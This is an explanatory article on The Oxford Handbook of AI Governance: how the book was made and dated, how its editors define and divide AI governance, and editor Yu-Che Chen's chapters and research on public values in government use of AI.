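# Yu-Che Chen and The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance

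## What is the handbook, and how was it made?

*The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* is a reference work on AI governance, the norms, institutions, policies and practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Oxford University Press released its chapters online one at a time from 2022 and published the printed book in 2024. About eighty authors wrote its forty-nine chapters, which fall into nine sections. Its seven editors include Yu-Che Chen, a professor of public administration at the University of Nebraska at Omaha.

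The book belongs to a large series, which Oxford University Press describes in *Oxford Handbooks* as surveys of original research, each on one subject and made up of essays it commissions from leading figures. Despite the name, they are not manuals, and unlike in most encyclopedias, a chapter's author may argue a case. In *Harms of AI*, for example, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) argues that unregulated AI may damage competition, wages and democratic debate. He warns at the outset that his arguments are theoretical and that there is too little evidence to tell whether the mechanisms he describes matter in practice.

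By 2024 the series had more than 1,400 handbooks across eighteen subjects, according to Oxford University Press' flyer for libraries, *Oxford Handbooks Online* (2024). In the flyer, the publisher recommends them to scholars at four-year colleges and universities and at law schools. The US trade listing for Bullock, Chen and colleagues (2024), *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, gives a price of 220 dollars, and the hardback has 1,077 numbered pages. At that price and length, its most likely buyer is a university library, though the hosts of the book's launch called it essential reading for anyone interested in the future of AI.

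Some authors were not the established figures the series description suggests. *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance, Table of Contents*, an undated working list of the same forty-nine chapters, lists the posts authors held while the book was being prepared. At least eight were doctoral students, and others worked outside universities. Allan Dafoe, who wrote the opening chapter, was at the AI laboratory DeepMind. Jack Clark was at the AI company Anthropic, Brian Higgins at a law firm and Kurt Glaze at the US Social Security Administration.

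### The editors

The publisher's page for the Indian edition of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (Bullock, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the posts the seven editors held at about the time of the first printing. Justin B. Bullock, a scholar of public administration and public policy, was an affiliate associate professor at the University of Washington's Evans School. Valerie M. Hudson, an international relations scholar, held a chair at Texas A&M University's Bush School of Government and Public Service. Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher by training, taught public administration and international affairs at Syracuse University's Maxwell School. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist, was an assistant professor of the politics of AI at the same school. Anton Korinek was a professor of economics at the University of Virginia and led work on the economics of AI at the Centre for the Governance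 of AI, a research organisation where Zhang was an affiliate. Matthew M. Young was an assistant professor of public administration at Leiden University.

Chen came to the handbook from research on digital government, the study of how public agencies use information technology. He earned his first degree, in chemical engineering, from National Taiwan University in 1990. He then earned a master's degree in public affairs and, in 2000, a doctorate in public policy from Indiana University Bloomington, according to the University of Nebraska at Omaha's profile, *Yu-Che Chen, Ph.D.* An early biography, IRMA International's *Yu-Che Chen*, lists him as an assistant professor of e-government and public management at Northern Illinois University. By the time of the handbook, he was Isaacson Professor at Omaha and director of its Digital Governance and Analytics Lab. His profile dates the Isaacson chair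 to 2022–2024, but the University of Nebraska at Omaha's *Events & News* (2024) gives 2019–2025. Both date ranges include the release of the first chapters online and the publication of the printed book.

Chen's best-known earlier book, *Managing Digital Governance* (2017), offers public administrators a framework and specific techniques for using digital innovation to advance public values, the standards that citizens may expect of government whatever its policies. It has separate chapters on open government, services designed around citizens, information and knowledge management, privacy and security, and the performance of government technology. None of these chapters is devoted to AI, but Chen carried the book's concern with how an agency should run its technology, and for whose benefit, into his later work on AI.

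Chen changed posts while the handbook was reaching readers. He became interim director of Omaha's School of Public Administration on 1 July 2024, and in 2025 he moved from the Isaacson professorship to the Kathleen D. Seline Professorship, so his title varies with the date of the biography. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Yu-Che Chen* records his election as a fellow in 2025 and lists him as director of the school.

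The seven editors divided the book's nine sections among themselves. Chen and Young shared two, Bullock and Himmelreich took two each, and Hudson, Korinek and Zhang took one each. All seven signed the introduction, and each also wrote or co-wrote at least one chapter.

### How the group came together

Some of the editors had worked together before. In 2019 Young, Bullock and Jesse Lecy published a paper on "artificial discretion", their term for using AI in tasks that would otherwise need an official's judgment. They weighed its possible gains in cost and quality against its risks to equity and political acceptance. In 2021 Young, Himmelreich, Bullock and Kyoung-Cheol Kim asked how AI might raise or lower the risk of "administrative evil", serious harm that officials do in their ordinary duties without seeing it as wrong. Kim later wrote a chapter of the handbook with Bullock, Young and Hsini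 Huang.

Other editors were connected through their workplaces. Bullock taught at the Bush School from 2014 to 2021, according to the Global Governance Institute's *Our Experts*, and Hudson has her chair there. Himmelreich and Zhang were colleagues at Syracuse, and Zhang and Korinek both had ties to the Centre for the Governance of AI. One editor could plausibly have recruited another through these links, but the evidence is weak because the affiliations date from the time of printing and some may have begun after the invitations. Chen's connection to the group is the least clear. He shared a field with Bullock and Young, but none of the earlier publications selected on his university profile was co-authored with another editor.

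The public record does not appear to show who first proposed the handbook or how the seven editors came to work on it. Bullock seems the most likely person to have proposed it, since the Global Governance Institute and the hosts of a podcast interview with him, Age of AI's *AI Governance with Justin Bullock*, both call him the lead editor. But a lead editor is not always the person who had the idea, and it is unclear from that label how his work differed from the other editors'.

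Editors of such books sometimes describe how they were made. In their *Editors' Preface* to *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, a neighbouring volume in the series, Dubber, Pasquale and Das (2019) date the idea to late 2017 and say that invitations went out to possible contributors in the summer of 2018, by which time they had shortened the working title. No similar account has turned up for the governance handbook, so its history has to start with the first traces of its chapters.

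### From first drafts to printed book

At least two contributors had drafted their chapters by 2021. Acemoglu released his essay that year as a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US organisation that circulates economists' papers before formal publication. Daniel Susskind had a draft of his chapter on technological unemployment on his website, updated on 21 September 2021. Acemoglu (2023) still cited Susskind's draft as forthcoming in written testimony to a US Senate committee in November 2023.

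Oxford University Press publishes the series online first, putting each chapter on its site once it has passed peer review and before the book is printed. In a flyer, *Oxford Handbooks Online* (2019), the publisher promised libraries that chapters would appear immediately after review and that new articles would arrive every month. This suits a subject that changes quickly, because a finished chapter doesn't have to wait for the other forty-eight, but it also means the book has no single publication date.

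The earliest dated record of the handbook's own site is in Princeton University Library's catalogue. A cataloguer viewed the site on 10 February 2022 and entered it as Bullock (2022), *The Oxford handbook of AI governance*, with Bullock as the only editor and "databases" as the format. The entry includes a notice, evidently from the publisher, that the handbook was still in development and that its table of contents would grow as more articles passed review. According to the notice, the online publication date of the whole handbook is the date its first article appeared.

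Chen's own chapter, *Governing AI systems for public values* (2022), was one of the early chapters to appear. The University of Massachusetts Boston, where his co-author Michael Ahn teaches, dates it to 14 February 2022. A preprint of another chapter, first posted on 20 February 2022, lists all seven editors and describes the book as forthcoming that year.

That preprint, only ten days apart from the cataloguer's visit, makes it unlikely that Bullock began alone and the other six joined after publication had started. The publisher's July 2023 heading for Acemoglu's chapter suggests a simpler explanation for the single name at Princeton. It lists the editors as "Justin B. Bullock (ed.) et al.", so a cataloguer working from a similar heading would have had only one name to record.

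Chapters were still going online in 2023. Acemoglu's appeared on 18 July, seventeen months after the date on Chen's. The printed book followed in spring 2024. Two research groups at Purdue University, the International Politics and Responsible Tech lab and the Governance and Responsible AI Lab, arranged a launch. Purdue's invitation, *Virtual Book Launch* (2024), listed all seven editors as speakers at a one-hour Zoom event on 22 April.

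Booksellers give different publication dates for the hardback. The US listing gives April 2024. One British shop gives 19 April, three days before the launch (Oxford University Press, 2024), while another, which was taking advance orders, expected it on 20 June (Oxford University Press, 2024). A third British shop (Hudson, Chen and colleagues, 2024) and a German bookseller (Oxford University Press, *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, 2024) both give 17 October. The German bookseller dates the e-book to April.

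The Bavarian library network's catalogue entry for Bullock, Chen and colleagues (2024), *The Oxford handbook of AI governance*, was last changed on 13 May 2024 and links to contents pages that Bamberg's university library had scanned. Copies had therefore probably reached Germany by mid-May, five months before the October date. April 2024 is the best date for first publication in print, and the later dates more likely reflect supply to European shops than a second edition.

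A separate Indian hardback is dated 31 October 2025 and has its own ISBN. It costs 2,450 rupees, roughly an eighth of the US list price. It lists the same forty-nine chapters and section editors, so the later date does not indicate a revision.

### Why citations of one chapter carry different years

Dates in references to the handbook are confusing mostly because chapters were published online before the book was printed. An author who cites a chapter can reasonably use the year of an early draft, the year the publisher assigns to the whole online book, the year the chapter went online, or the year of the printed volume. For Acemoglu's essay, all four years differ. The earliest is the year of the working paper, Acemoglu (2021), *Harms of AI*.

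| Year | What the year refers to |
|---|---|
| 2021 | The working paper |
| 2022 | The online handbook as a whole, which takes the date of its first chapter |
| 2023 | The chapter itself, online from 18 July |
| 2024 | The printed book, where the essay is chapter 34 and starts on page 660 |

Even the year of the online book as a whole differs between sources. It is 2022 in the publisher's heading on Acemoglu's chapter, but 2023 in the Bavarian record for the online version.

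Page numbers are a further complication, because chapters had only the publisher's online numbering until the book was in print. Acemoglu's ran from C65P1 to C65N5. The 65 matches the end of the chapter's permanent web identifier, not its place in the book, which has only forty-nine chapters. Once the print pages existed, people began to combine them with the older dates. The University of Massachusetts Boston's record gives the print pages of Chen and Ahn's chapter, 421–440, but keeps the date of February 2022. The reference list of *Embodied AI* (2025), a paper on policy for AI in physical machines, likewise gives the print pages of the chapter by Korinek and Megan Juelfs, 746–776, with the date April 2023.

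The 2024 edition is the one to use for tracing a quotation, since the page numbers come from it. A chapter's online date is a better guide than the edition's date to what its author could have known when writing, and the date of an earlier draft, if there is one, is better still.

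## How do the editors define AI governance and divide the field?

The editors' joint introduction, which fills the first twenty pages of the printed book, defines governance as "the process by which societal activity is organised, coordinated, steered ..." (quoted in Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026, *What Does AI Success Look Like?*). This definition covers governance in general and mentions neither AI nor governments, so under it a company, a professional body or a trade union can also govern. It also leaves open whether people steer AI or use it to steer other things.

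According to the publisher's abstract in the Bavarian library record for Bullock and colleagues, the handbook examines how AI and governance systems influence each other.

AI changes governance when people in authority use it to make or enforce decisions. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, writes in the abstract of his chapter on power that states, local governments and employers use AI to exercise power over others, and that AI allows power to become more concentrated (MINT Research, *Chapter on AI and Power in Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*).

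Governance also changes AI, and weak governance can affect it as much as strong governance. Allan Dafoe argues in the opening chapter that a race to develop advanced AI gives each competitor a reason to cut corners on safety. Global institutions could in principle restrain the race, so the safety of the resulting systems depends partly on whether such institutions exist.

The first essay in Mahrenbach's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, is about a similar distinction, between "governance of AI" and "governance by AI".

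On its page for Bullock and colleagues' handbook, the publisher argues that the book covers so much because AI raises old questions of politics, democracy and administration and adds new difficulties through its influence on markets, international relations, healthcare, science and political activism. The publisher also promises a global perspective from authors of many disciplines and cultural backgrounds.

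The contributors span many disciplines, but their geographical range is narrower. Nearly all of those listed in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance, Table of Contents* had posts in the United States or Europe. The exceptions include Lazar, Hsini Huang in Taiwan, Zoe Stanley-Lockman in Singapore, and David Valle-Cruz and Rodrigo Sandoval-Almazán in Mexico.

### Dafoe's case for a broad field

Dafoe's own definition in *AI Governance* has a descriptive part and a normative part. Descriptively, AI governance means the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI. Normatively, it means the aspiration that these promote good decisions, meaning effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive ones. In his abstract, he instead describes the normative part as the policy and research efforts to make AI go well. On that wording, a scholar who studies how to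 regulate AI also takes part in governing it.

Like the editors, Dafoe stresses that governance is much more than what governments do. But his definition is specific to AI and covers only how institutions affect the technology. He writes at length about AI's effects on society, but treats them as reasons for governance, not as part of its definition.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on governing AI through control of computing power, has a similarly broad definition to his. It covers both study and practice, at local and global levels, and includes the systems that should govern AI as well as those that do.

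Dafoe argues that the field should be as ambitious as the problems it faces. He thinks AI could change welfare, wealth and power more than the industrial or nuclear revolutions did. He cites a 2021 survey of machine-learning researchers as evidence that this could happen within decades. The median forecast was an 8% chance of broadly human-level AI within ten years, 22% within twenty, and more than 50% by 2060.

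He then describes four groups of extreme risk:

- **Inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism.** Workers could lose the economic position that supports democracy, while surveillance and automated weapons could make dictatorships harder to overthrow.
- **War between great powers.** AI could speed up a crisis until it escalates faster than people can manage.
- **Loss of control.** Advanced systems could act against their users' intentions. Dafoe compares this with society's old difficulty in controlling armies, corporations and political parties.
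- **Erosion of values.** Competition could push states and companies to give up privacy, equality or anything else that slows them down.

No single discipline covers all four. Dafoe cites the handbook's chapters by Korinek and Juelfs, Carles Boix, and Acemoglu on the effects on work and democracy, and the chapter by Michael Horowitz and colleagues on war.

The nature of the technology is also a reason to define the field broadly. Dafoe analyzes AI as a general purpose technology, an information technology and an intelligence technology. General purpose technologies, such as steam engines and electricity, are useful in many processes and make further inventions possible. They tend to increase total wealth while shifting it between groups, and the expected losers may resist. They usually have military as well as civilian uses, which makes arms control difficult. If AI is like this, its effects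 will extend beyond any one industry or ministry.

Dafoe also wants the field to include people with different motives. Some scholars see a conflict between work on present harms, such as discrimination, and work on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. He thinks this division is often misplaced, because both sides need much of the same research and many of the same policies. He recommends "scalable governance", meaning solutions to pressing problems that will also help with more extreme ones later.

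This is convincing where one measure serves both purposes. Independent testing, for instance, could detect bias in a hiring system today and a dangerous ability in a more powerful system later. The argument is less convincing about priorities, since two groups can accept each other's concerns and still compete for the same money or regulator's time.

In *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, Daniel Schiff (2026), a political scientist at Purdue University, observes that narrow rules, such as those on bias or privacy, are easier to turn into measurements and software tools, and so easier to enforce. But they can miss harms that do not come from any single system or company. Broader rules can address inequality or environmental damage, but their aims are hard to measure and they may be expensive to carry out. His point is compatible with Dafoe's, since researchers can study more problems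 than a regulator can police.

### What narrower definitions leave out

Much management research uses "AI governance" to mean an organisation's internal system of rules, practices and processes for keeping its use of AI in line with its strategy and values, the law, ethical principles and the demands of its stakeholders.

A newer handbook, published by Edward Elgar, starts instead with global governance. Furendal and Lundgren (2026), in *Introduction to the Handbook on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, define this as the formal and informal arrangements through which collective action takes place beyond the nation state. The contributors to the handbook's twenty-four chapters study attempts to shape AI through cross-border cooperation and regulation. Some explain existing arrangements, and others use ethics and philosophy to assess them.

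To illustrate the difference, suppose a local welfare agency buys a foreign company's system for scoring benefit claims by their risk of fraud. Staff investigate claims with high scores and withhold payment until they finish.

The organisational definition focuses on the agency's own procedures, such as who approved the purchase, how staff test the scores and when a caseworker may override one. The law matters mainly as requirements the agency must meet. The definition largely excludes the question of whether the legislature should allow such scoring at all. It includes claimants who campaign against the system only if the agency counts them as stakeholders.

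The cross-border definition covers any international standard that the company follows and any treaty that applies. In the European Union it covers more of the agency's work because, as Golpayegani and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act binds governments and companies directly, without national laws to implement it. But the definition would normally leave out the caseworker's power to override a score and any purely national right of appeal. Furendal and Lundgren chose this subject deliberately, but the local rules may matter most to a claimant whose payment has stopped.

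Dafoe's definition includes all of these, from the override rule to the treaty. The handbook's two-way framing adds the system's effect on the agency. If caseworkers come to defer to the scores, decisions will depend on a company's model instead of their judgment, and the agency will be governing claimants through AI, however well or badly the AI is governed.

The wider definitions are better for understanding the whole case, but the organisational definition is more useful for deciding who must fix the problem, because it assigns duties to a particular body.

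### The nine sections

The table lists the nine sections in order. The questions summarise the chapters' subjects and are not the editors' wording. Each page count runs from the start of a section's first chapter to the start of the next section's first chapter or, for the last section, to the index.

| Section | Section editor | Chapters | Pages | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Introduction and Overview | Bullock | 5 | 108 | What is AI governance, and what is at stake? |
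| II. Value Foundations | Himmelreich | 7 | 124 | By what values should people judge AI? |
| III. Regulatory Ecosystem | Hudson | 6 | 130 | What rules and institutions could regulate it? |
| IV. Frameworks and Approaches | Chen and Young | 4 | 78 | How can organisations, especially public ones, organise its governance? |
| V. Assessment and Implementation | Young and Chen | 5 | 92 | How can anyone check that AI systems and their governance work? |
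| VI. Governance from the Ground Up | Zhang | 5 | 88 | What do the public, workers and affected communities think, and what can they do? |
| VII. Economic Dimensions | Korinek | 5 | 138 | How will AI affect work, prosperity and democracy? |
| VIII. Domestic Policy Applications | Himmelreich | 5 | 102 | What problems arise in particular areas, such as healthcare, policing and finance? |
| IX. International Politics | Bullock | 7 | 162 | How do states compete and cooperate over AI? |

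Some sections correspond closely to academic disciplines. Philosophers wrote most of section II, which has chapters on fairness, privacy, accountability, explainability, power, structural injustice and community. Economists wrote most of section VII. But the section editors' fields do not always match the subjects of their sections. Hudson, an international relations scholar, edited the section on regulation, while Bullock, from public administration, edited the one on international politics.

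The boundaries are also loose in places. According to its full title, section VI covers views from the public, affected communities and activists within the technology industry. Zhang's chapter on public opinion and Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and J. S. Tan's chapter on workers clearly belong there. Toby Shevlane's chapter on structured access, which concerns the conditions developers set for using their systems, fits less easily.

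The chapter on AI in decisions by the US Social Security Administration is in section VIII, with the other domestic applications. It would fit equally well in section V, beside Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai's chapter on automated administration. A reader interested in one problem, such as the welfare agency's scoring system, would need to look in several sections.

### Benefits, harms and whose goals count

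Two more chapters in section I explain what AI governance is supposed to achieve. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, say its role is to take practical steps to reduce the risk of harm from AI while allowing the benefits of innovation. This is narrower than Dafoe's descriptive definition, which would still count a rule that protected a harmful monopoly as governance, though bad governance.

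Whittlestone and Clarke divide the benefits of AI into three kinds. AI can help people live longer and better lives, for example through more accurate cancer screening. It can help societies tackle shared problems, as when researchers used machine learning to predict the spread of Zika and Covid-19. It might also assist moral progress and cooperation, perhaps by questioning people's reasoning as Socrates did, or by making translation easier.

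They describe five kinds of harm, the first of which is more frequent or severe conflict. They compare automated military decisions with the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms caused a trillion-dollar fall in the stock market in about 36 minutes. A military version could be worse because there is no authority above states to enforce a failsafe.

The second is greater vulnerability to attack and accident. Researchers made an image-recognition model mistake a stop sign for a yield sign by changing the picture in ways people could not see. As more of society depends on such systems, similar attacks could endanger many lives. Requiring a person to approve each decision may not be enough protection if the systems act too fast for anyone to check or in ways too hard to understand.

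The third harm is the concentration of power. Companies with the largest market share have the most data, computing power and skilled staff, which lets them build better products and gain more of the market. The remaining two harms are damage to society's ability to solve problems and the loss of control over the future to AI systems.

The evidence for these harms is uneven. Researchers have measured facial recognition systems performing much worse on darker faces, and Amazon built a recruitment system that marked down applications showing that the candidate was a woman. By contrast, Whittlestone and Clarke infer from known weaknesses that many driverless cars could crash at the same time. They acknowledge that even AI's present effects are hard to assess, because they spread unevenly through society and are difficult to separate from the effects of other changes.

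Even with better evidence, people could still disagree about which uses of AI are beneficial. Many groups endorse privacy as a principle, but most people would presumably give up some of it for life-saving medical treatments. Cultures will differ on how much, and there may be no obvious way to choose between their views. Whittlestone and Clarke conclude that governance also needs ways of making decisions that people with different values will accept as legitimate.

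In their chapter *Aligned with Whom?*, Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit ask whose goals an AI system should serve. "Alignment" usually means getting a system to pursue the goals people intend. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, in which the system serves its operator, from social alignment, in which it serves society.

If the invented welfare agency wants to find fraud but its system flags people who merely fill in forms badly, the system lacks direct alignment. Better design and testing might solve that. But suppose the system does exactly what the agency wants, and the agency cares only about saving money. Honest claimants could still wait weeks for payments they need. Making the system more obedient would not help them, because the problem is now the agency's goals, which laws, courts or elections must correct.

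Dafoe defines alignment in the direct sense, as giving an AI system the intentions of the person it acts for. But he expects the problem of controlling AI to become entangled with the problem of controlling powerful organisations. Progress on direct alignment could then leave society worse off if it gave a harmful organisation a more reliable tool. Social alignment is also difficult because a society rarely has a single set of goals, so someone has to decide between competing ones.

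### What the order of the sections implies

The chapters on values come before those on regulation, which suggests that people need standards for judging AI before they can write good rules for it. This is partly right, since a regulator can't test a system for fairness without some idea of what fairness is. But Whittlestone and Clarke's privacy example shows that writing rules can also help people work out their standards. People may agree on a principle and discover how much they disagree about it only when they have to write a rule.

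The book also covers domestic uses of AI before international politics, moving from problems that one government can address to those that require several. Dafoe's opening chapter suggests a different priority, since he considers competition between great powers among the hardest things to govern and thinks that avoiding the greatest risks may ultimately require strong global institutions.

The section on international politics comes last, but it is also the longest, so its position is poor evidence that the editors thought it less important. The order also mattered little to the first online readers, since the chapters did not appear in sequence.

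## What did Yu-Che Chen contribute?

Most of the nine chapters that Chen edited with Matthew Young, including the one he wrote with Michael Ahn, are about government agencies' own use of AI. This is also the main subject of Chen's research on AI.

The handbook's table of contents lists Chen first for section IV, "Frameworks and Approaches for AI Governance", and Young first for section V, "Assessment and Implementation of AI Governance". Elsewhere the book lists its editors alphabetically, so the reversed order in section V probably means Young led it.

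Some contributors had professional ties to the two editors. Ahn had presented research on AI in government with Chen in April 2021, according to the University of Nebraska at Omaha's *Digital Governance and Analytics Lab*. Alex Ingrams and Bram Klievink, who wrote on transparency, worked at Leiden University, as Young did.

By early 2021 Chen also had an indirect link to Bullock and Young through Yi-Fan Wang, who joined Chen's lab as a doctoral student that January and became a regular co-author. The University of Nebraska at Omaha's *Yi-Fan Wang* lists a 2020 paper that Wang wrote with Bullock and Young on AI and discretion in public service.

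### The chapters he edited

Chen and Ahn's chapter is the third in Section IV. The first, by Bullock, Hsini Huang, Kyoung-Cheol Kim and Young, is about the challenge that AI governance poses for public organisations. In the second, Bernd Wirtz, Paul Langer and Jan Weyerer, of the German University of Administrative Sciences Speyer, present an "ecosystem" framework of AI governance.

In the section's last chapter, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) draws seven lessons from system safety, a field that has dealt with accidents in partly automated systems for decades. He argues that safety depends jointly on the technology, the people around it and their institutions. On this view, an accurate model can still do harm if staff trust it too much or nobody handles complaints.

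Section V begins with the question of when an agency should automate. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, argue that automated systems should be compared with the people who do the work now, who get tired, favour evidence that confirms their beliefs and differ from one another. Decisions on US disability benefits, for instance, vary markedly between officials.

They cite research projecting that machine learning could cut pretrial jailing by up to 42% with no rise in crime, and help water-pollution inspectors find up to 600% more violators. Neither figure comes from an agency that adopted the tools. The actual uses they describe are more modest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses AI to categorise injury reports from more than 200,000 businesses, and the Federal Communications Commission has used it to sort 22 million public comments.

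Coglianese and Lai find no intrinsic barrier to such tools in US law. They advise administrators to check that the preconditions for using AI are in place, ask whether the tool is likely to outperform the existing process, and prepare for public or legal controversy.

In *Transparency's Role in AI Governance* (2022), Ingrams and Klievink identify four scholarly approaches to making government AI transparent: constructivist, democratization, legal and capacity-building. The approaches assign responsibility to different institutions, and scholars also disagree about whether the audience should be citizens or experts. Ingrams and Klievink argue that the approaches are compatible, and they combine them in a case study of smart energy meters.

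The other three chapters cover particular methods and tasks. Inioluwa Deborah Raji examines the form, process and consequences of AI audits, and Nicol Turner Lee writes about rating systems that give developers an incentive to reduce bias. David Valle-Cruz and Rodrigo Sandoval-Almazán discuss AI in the policy cycle, in which governments choose, carry out and evaluate policies.

At least five of the nine chapters deal with government mainly as a user of AI. The chapters by Dobbe, Raji and Turner Lee also apply to companies.

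### Public values as a standard for AI

Chapter 21 is titled *Governing AI systems for public values: Design Principles and a Process Framework*. Design principles describe what a system should be like, and a process framework sets out how an organisation should choose, build and run it.

A year later, Chen and Ahn took up the same subject with Wang in an open-access article, *Artificial Intelligence and Public Values* (2023). They combined a systematic literature review with a national survey of US government employees. They wanted to connect the values AI affects, the problems of governing it, and the proposed solutions, which earlier work had not studied together systematically.

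The review sorts public values into three groups:

- **Duty orientation** covers responsibility to citizens and compliance with the law.
- **Service orientation** covers transparency, effectiveness and efficiency.
- **Social orientation** covers accountability to the public, privacy, equality of treatment and access, fairness, justice, due process, inclusiveness and security.

The number of works cited for each value shows what scholars have concentrated on. Transparency and accountability have sixteen each, and privacy and responsibility to citizens have ten. Efficiency has two, and due process, the right to fair procedure when government makes a decision about someone, has one. These counts are a poor guide to importance, since due process may matter most to a person who has lost a benefit.

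The grouping is also debatable. Due process is a legal duty, yet it is grouped separately from compliance with the law. Autonomy appears only as something AI threatens, whereas *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) treats it as a central value and argues that transparency, accountability, fairness and privacy are no longer enough on their own.

The review sorts challenges and solutions into three groups as well, though not the same ones. The table gives examples.

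| Group | Challenges | Proposed solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Public values | Lack of transparency, lack of accountability, privacy, inequity | Explainable AI, privacy by design, attention to more public values |
| Data | Poor data, loss of control over AI, cost | Regulation, bias assessment, data audits, oversight committees |
| Society | Lost jobs, weak regulation, loss of officials' discretion | Collaborative governance, stakeholder participation |

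Regulation is the most cited solution, appearing in eight works. Explainable AI, which gives people reasons for a system's outputs, appears in six. An agency could use the table as a checklist, but citation counts don't show which solutions are effective.

### What government employees thought

The survey's 323 respondents were most optimistic about efficiency, a value that few works in the review addressed. Chen, Ahn and Wang report that 78% expected AI to substantially improve or transform efficiency, compared with 65% for effectiveness, 61% for decision making and 54% for accountability.

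Respondents were more divided about the drawbacks. About 51% agreed at least slightly that AI in their agency would take away their discretion, and 48% that it was likely to reduce transparency because algorithms are technical. About 47% agreed that the goals set for government AI could not fully reflect social values beyond technical efficiency. The average answer to each question was less than half a point above neutral on a seven-point scale.

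Support for disclosure was stronger. Three-quarters agreed that managers should have information about how an AI system's algorithms were developed, and 80% agreed that managers responsible for a service should have information about its data. About 64% supported disclosing each kind of information to the general public.

Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) argue in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* that transparency can help people understand decisions about them and shape the processes behind those decisions. Just publishing a technical description might achieve neither if claimants can't understand it or have no way to respond.

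Chen, Ahn and Wang cite a methods paper on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, which suggests that they recruited their survey respondents there. If so, the sample may lean towards employees who are comfortable with technology.

The other weakness is that the questions concern AI in general. An employee who pictured a chatbot and one who pictured a fraud-detection model could give the same answer about transparency for different reasons. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) proposes that when two technically different systems affect a public value differently, researchers should describe them precisely enough to tell them apart.

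### An eligibility system, step by step

Chen, Ahn and Wang also asked at which stages of a government AI project officials and the public should take part. The options were setting goals, developing the system, using it in decisions, assessing the impact of those decisions, or all four. These stages come from the survey and may not match the steps of the framework in chapter 21, but they offer a practical way to apply the values.

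Suppose a county agency helps poor households with heating bills and wants software to judge who qualifies.

Managers, caseworkers and claimants' groups would decide what counts as success. If speed were the only goal, the system could meet it by rejecting every incomplete form, so the group might also set a limit on wrongful refusals. To make the comparison that Coglianese and Lai recommend, the agency would first have to measure how often its caseworkers make mistakes now.

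During development, technical staff would check the data and choose the kind of system. If caseworkers had wrongly refused more applicants from one neighbourhood in the past, a model trained on their decisions could learn to do the same, so the agency would need a bias assessment. Privacy by design would mean collecting only the information needed to decide eligibility. If the law sets a clear income limit, a few fixed rules may work and be easier to explain than machine learning.

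When the software was in use, caseworkers would review refusals before they took effect. Applicants would receive a reason they could understand and a way to appeal. The agency would also have to give caseworkers enough time to disagree with the software, since a review lasting a few seconds wouldn't protect applicants.

**Impact.** An independent reviewer would compare the results with the original goals, including the results for people who gave up before finishing the form. The agency would need to be willing to withdraw the system. Chen, Ahn and Wang cite an August 2020 Guardian report on British councils that were scrapping algorithms used in benefit and welfare decisions.

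In the survey, 36% of respondents wanted officials involved at every stage, and 24% wanted the public involved at every stage. If we add that 24% to those who chose a single stage for the public, half of respondents wanted the public involved when agencies use AI in decisions, but only 38% when agencies set its goals. Those priorities are questionable, because the heating agency has already decided how many wrongful refusals to accept by the time it uses its software.

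### Chen's other research on AI

Chen first studied the research literature, then government employees, and then citizens. In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Public Governance* (2021), Zuiderwijk, Chen and Salem systematically reviewed existing studies and proposed a research agenda. The article introduced a special issue that Chen co-edited for *Government Information Quarterly*, a leading journal on digital government. It was later among the journal's ten most downloaded articles.

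The following year, the same journal published Ahn and Chen's study of government employees' perceptions of AI and their willingness to use it. The University of Nebraska at Omaha lists the study among Chen's selected publications. The university had also given him about $80,000 in 2021 for two years of research on the transparency and fairness of AI in government decisions.

His later papers with Wang and Shih-Yi Chien, a specialist in information systems, are about how people respond to AI. A 2023 paper covers citizens' intention to follow recommendations from a government-supported AI system, and a 2024 paper covers their trust in such systems. In 2025 Chien, Wang, Kuang-Ting Chen and Yu-Che Chen published a comparison of how people in Eastern and Western cultures perceive explainable AI.

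That comparison is directly relevant to the 2023 article, where explainable AI is one of the main remedies. If people in different cultures respond differently to the same explanation, an agency can't assume that a method tested in one country will satisfy applicants in another, or even all the applicants in one city. It would have to test explanations on the people it serves.

Chen also introduced a course on AI policy and governance at Omaha in 2020 and led a conference there in 2021 on digital innovation for public values. In 2024 he co-founded the Digital Government Society's chapter on AI and government, according to his university's lab page.

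### When values conflict

The main difficulty with a list of public values is that an agency often can't satisfy all of them. The heating agency may need data on ethnicity to check whether its software treats ethnic groups equally, but some applicants would prefer to keep that information private. Human review of every refusal protects due process but delays help for other applicants.

Chen, Ahn and Wang conclude that governments should include a wide range of values and rely on stakeholders' participation and collaboration. This helps reveal conflicts but does not settle them. A longer list of values creates more possible conflicts, and a wider group of participants may disagree more.

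People can share values and still rank them differently, as in Whittlestone and Clarke's privacy example. In *Which Public Values are Most Important?*, Favero, Jensen and colleagues (2025) use a representative US sample to examine how people's priorities relate to their political ideology and their motivation for public service. An agency that relies on its own staff's ranking may therefore be making a political choice without noticing.

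A different approach is to look for clear failures. In their work on government AI, Schiff and colleagues describe seven criteria that Barry Bozeman, a public administration scholar, devised for judging whether public values have failed. These criteria could help an agency identify an unacceptable system. But Bozeman's concept of public values depends on a "normative consensus" about how government should act, which is missing when people disagree about whether privacy or equal treatment should give way.

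Public deliberation is a more promising way to make the choice. *What Do We Want From AI?*, a spring 2026 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, recommends giving citizens time to learn about a technology, discuss it together and work out their priorities. Views formed this way are less likely to change quickly, and the process can reveal common ground even in a polarised country. But it is slow, so a small agency could hardly use it for every purchase.

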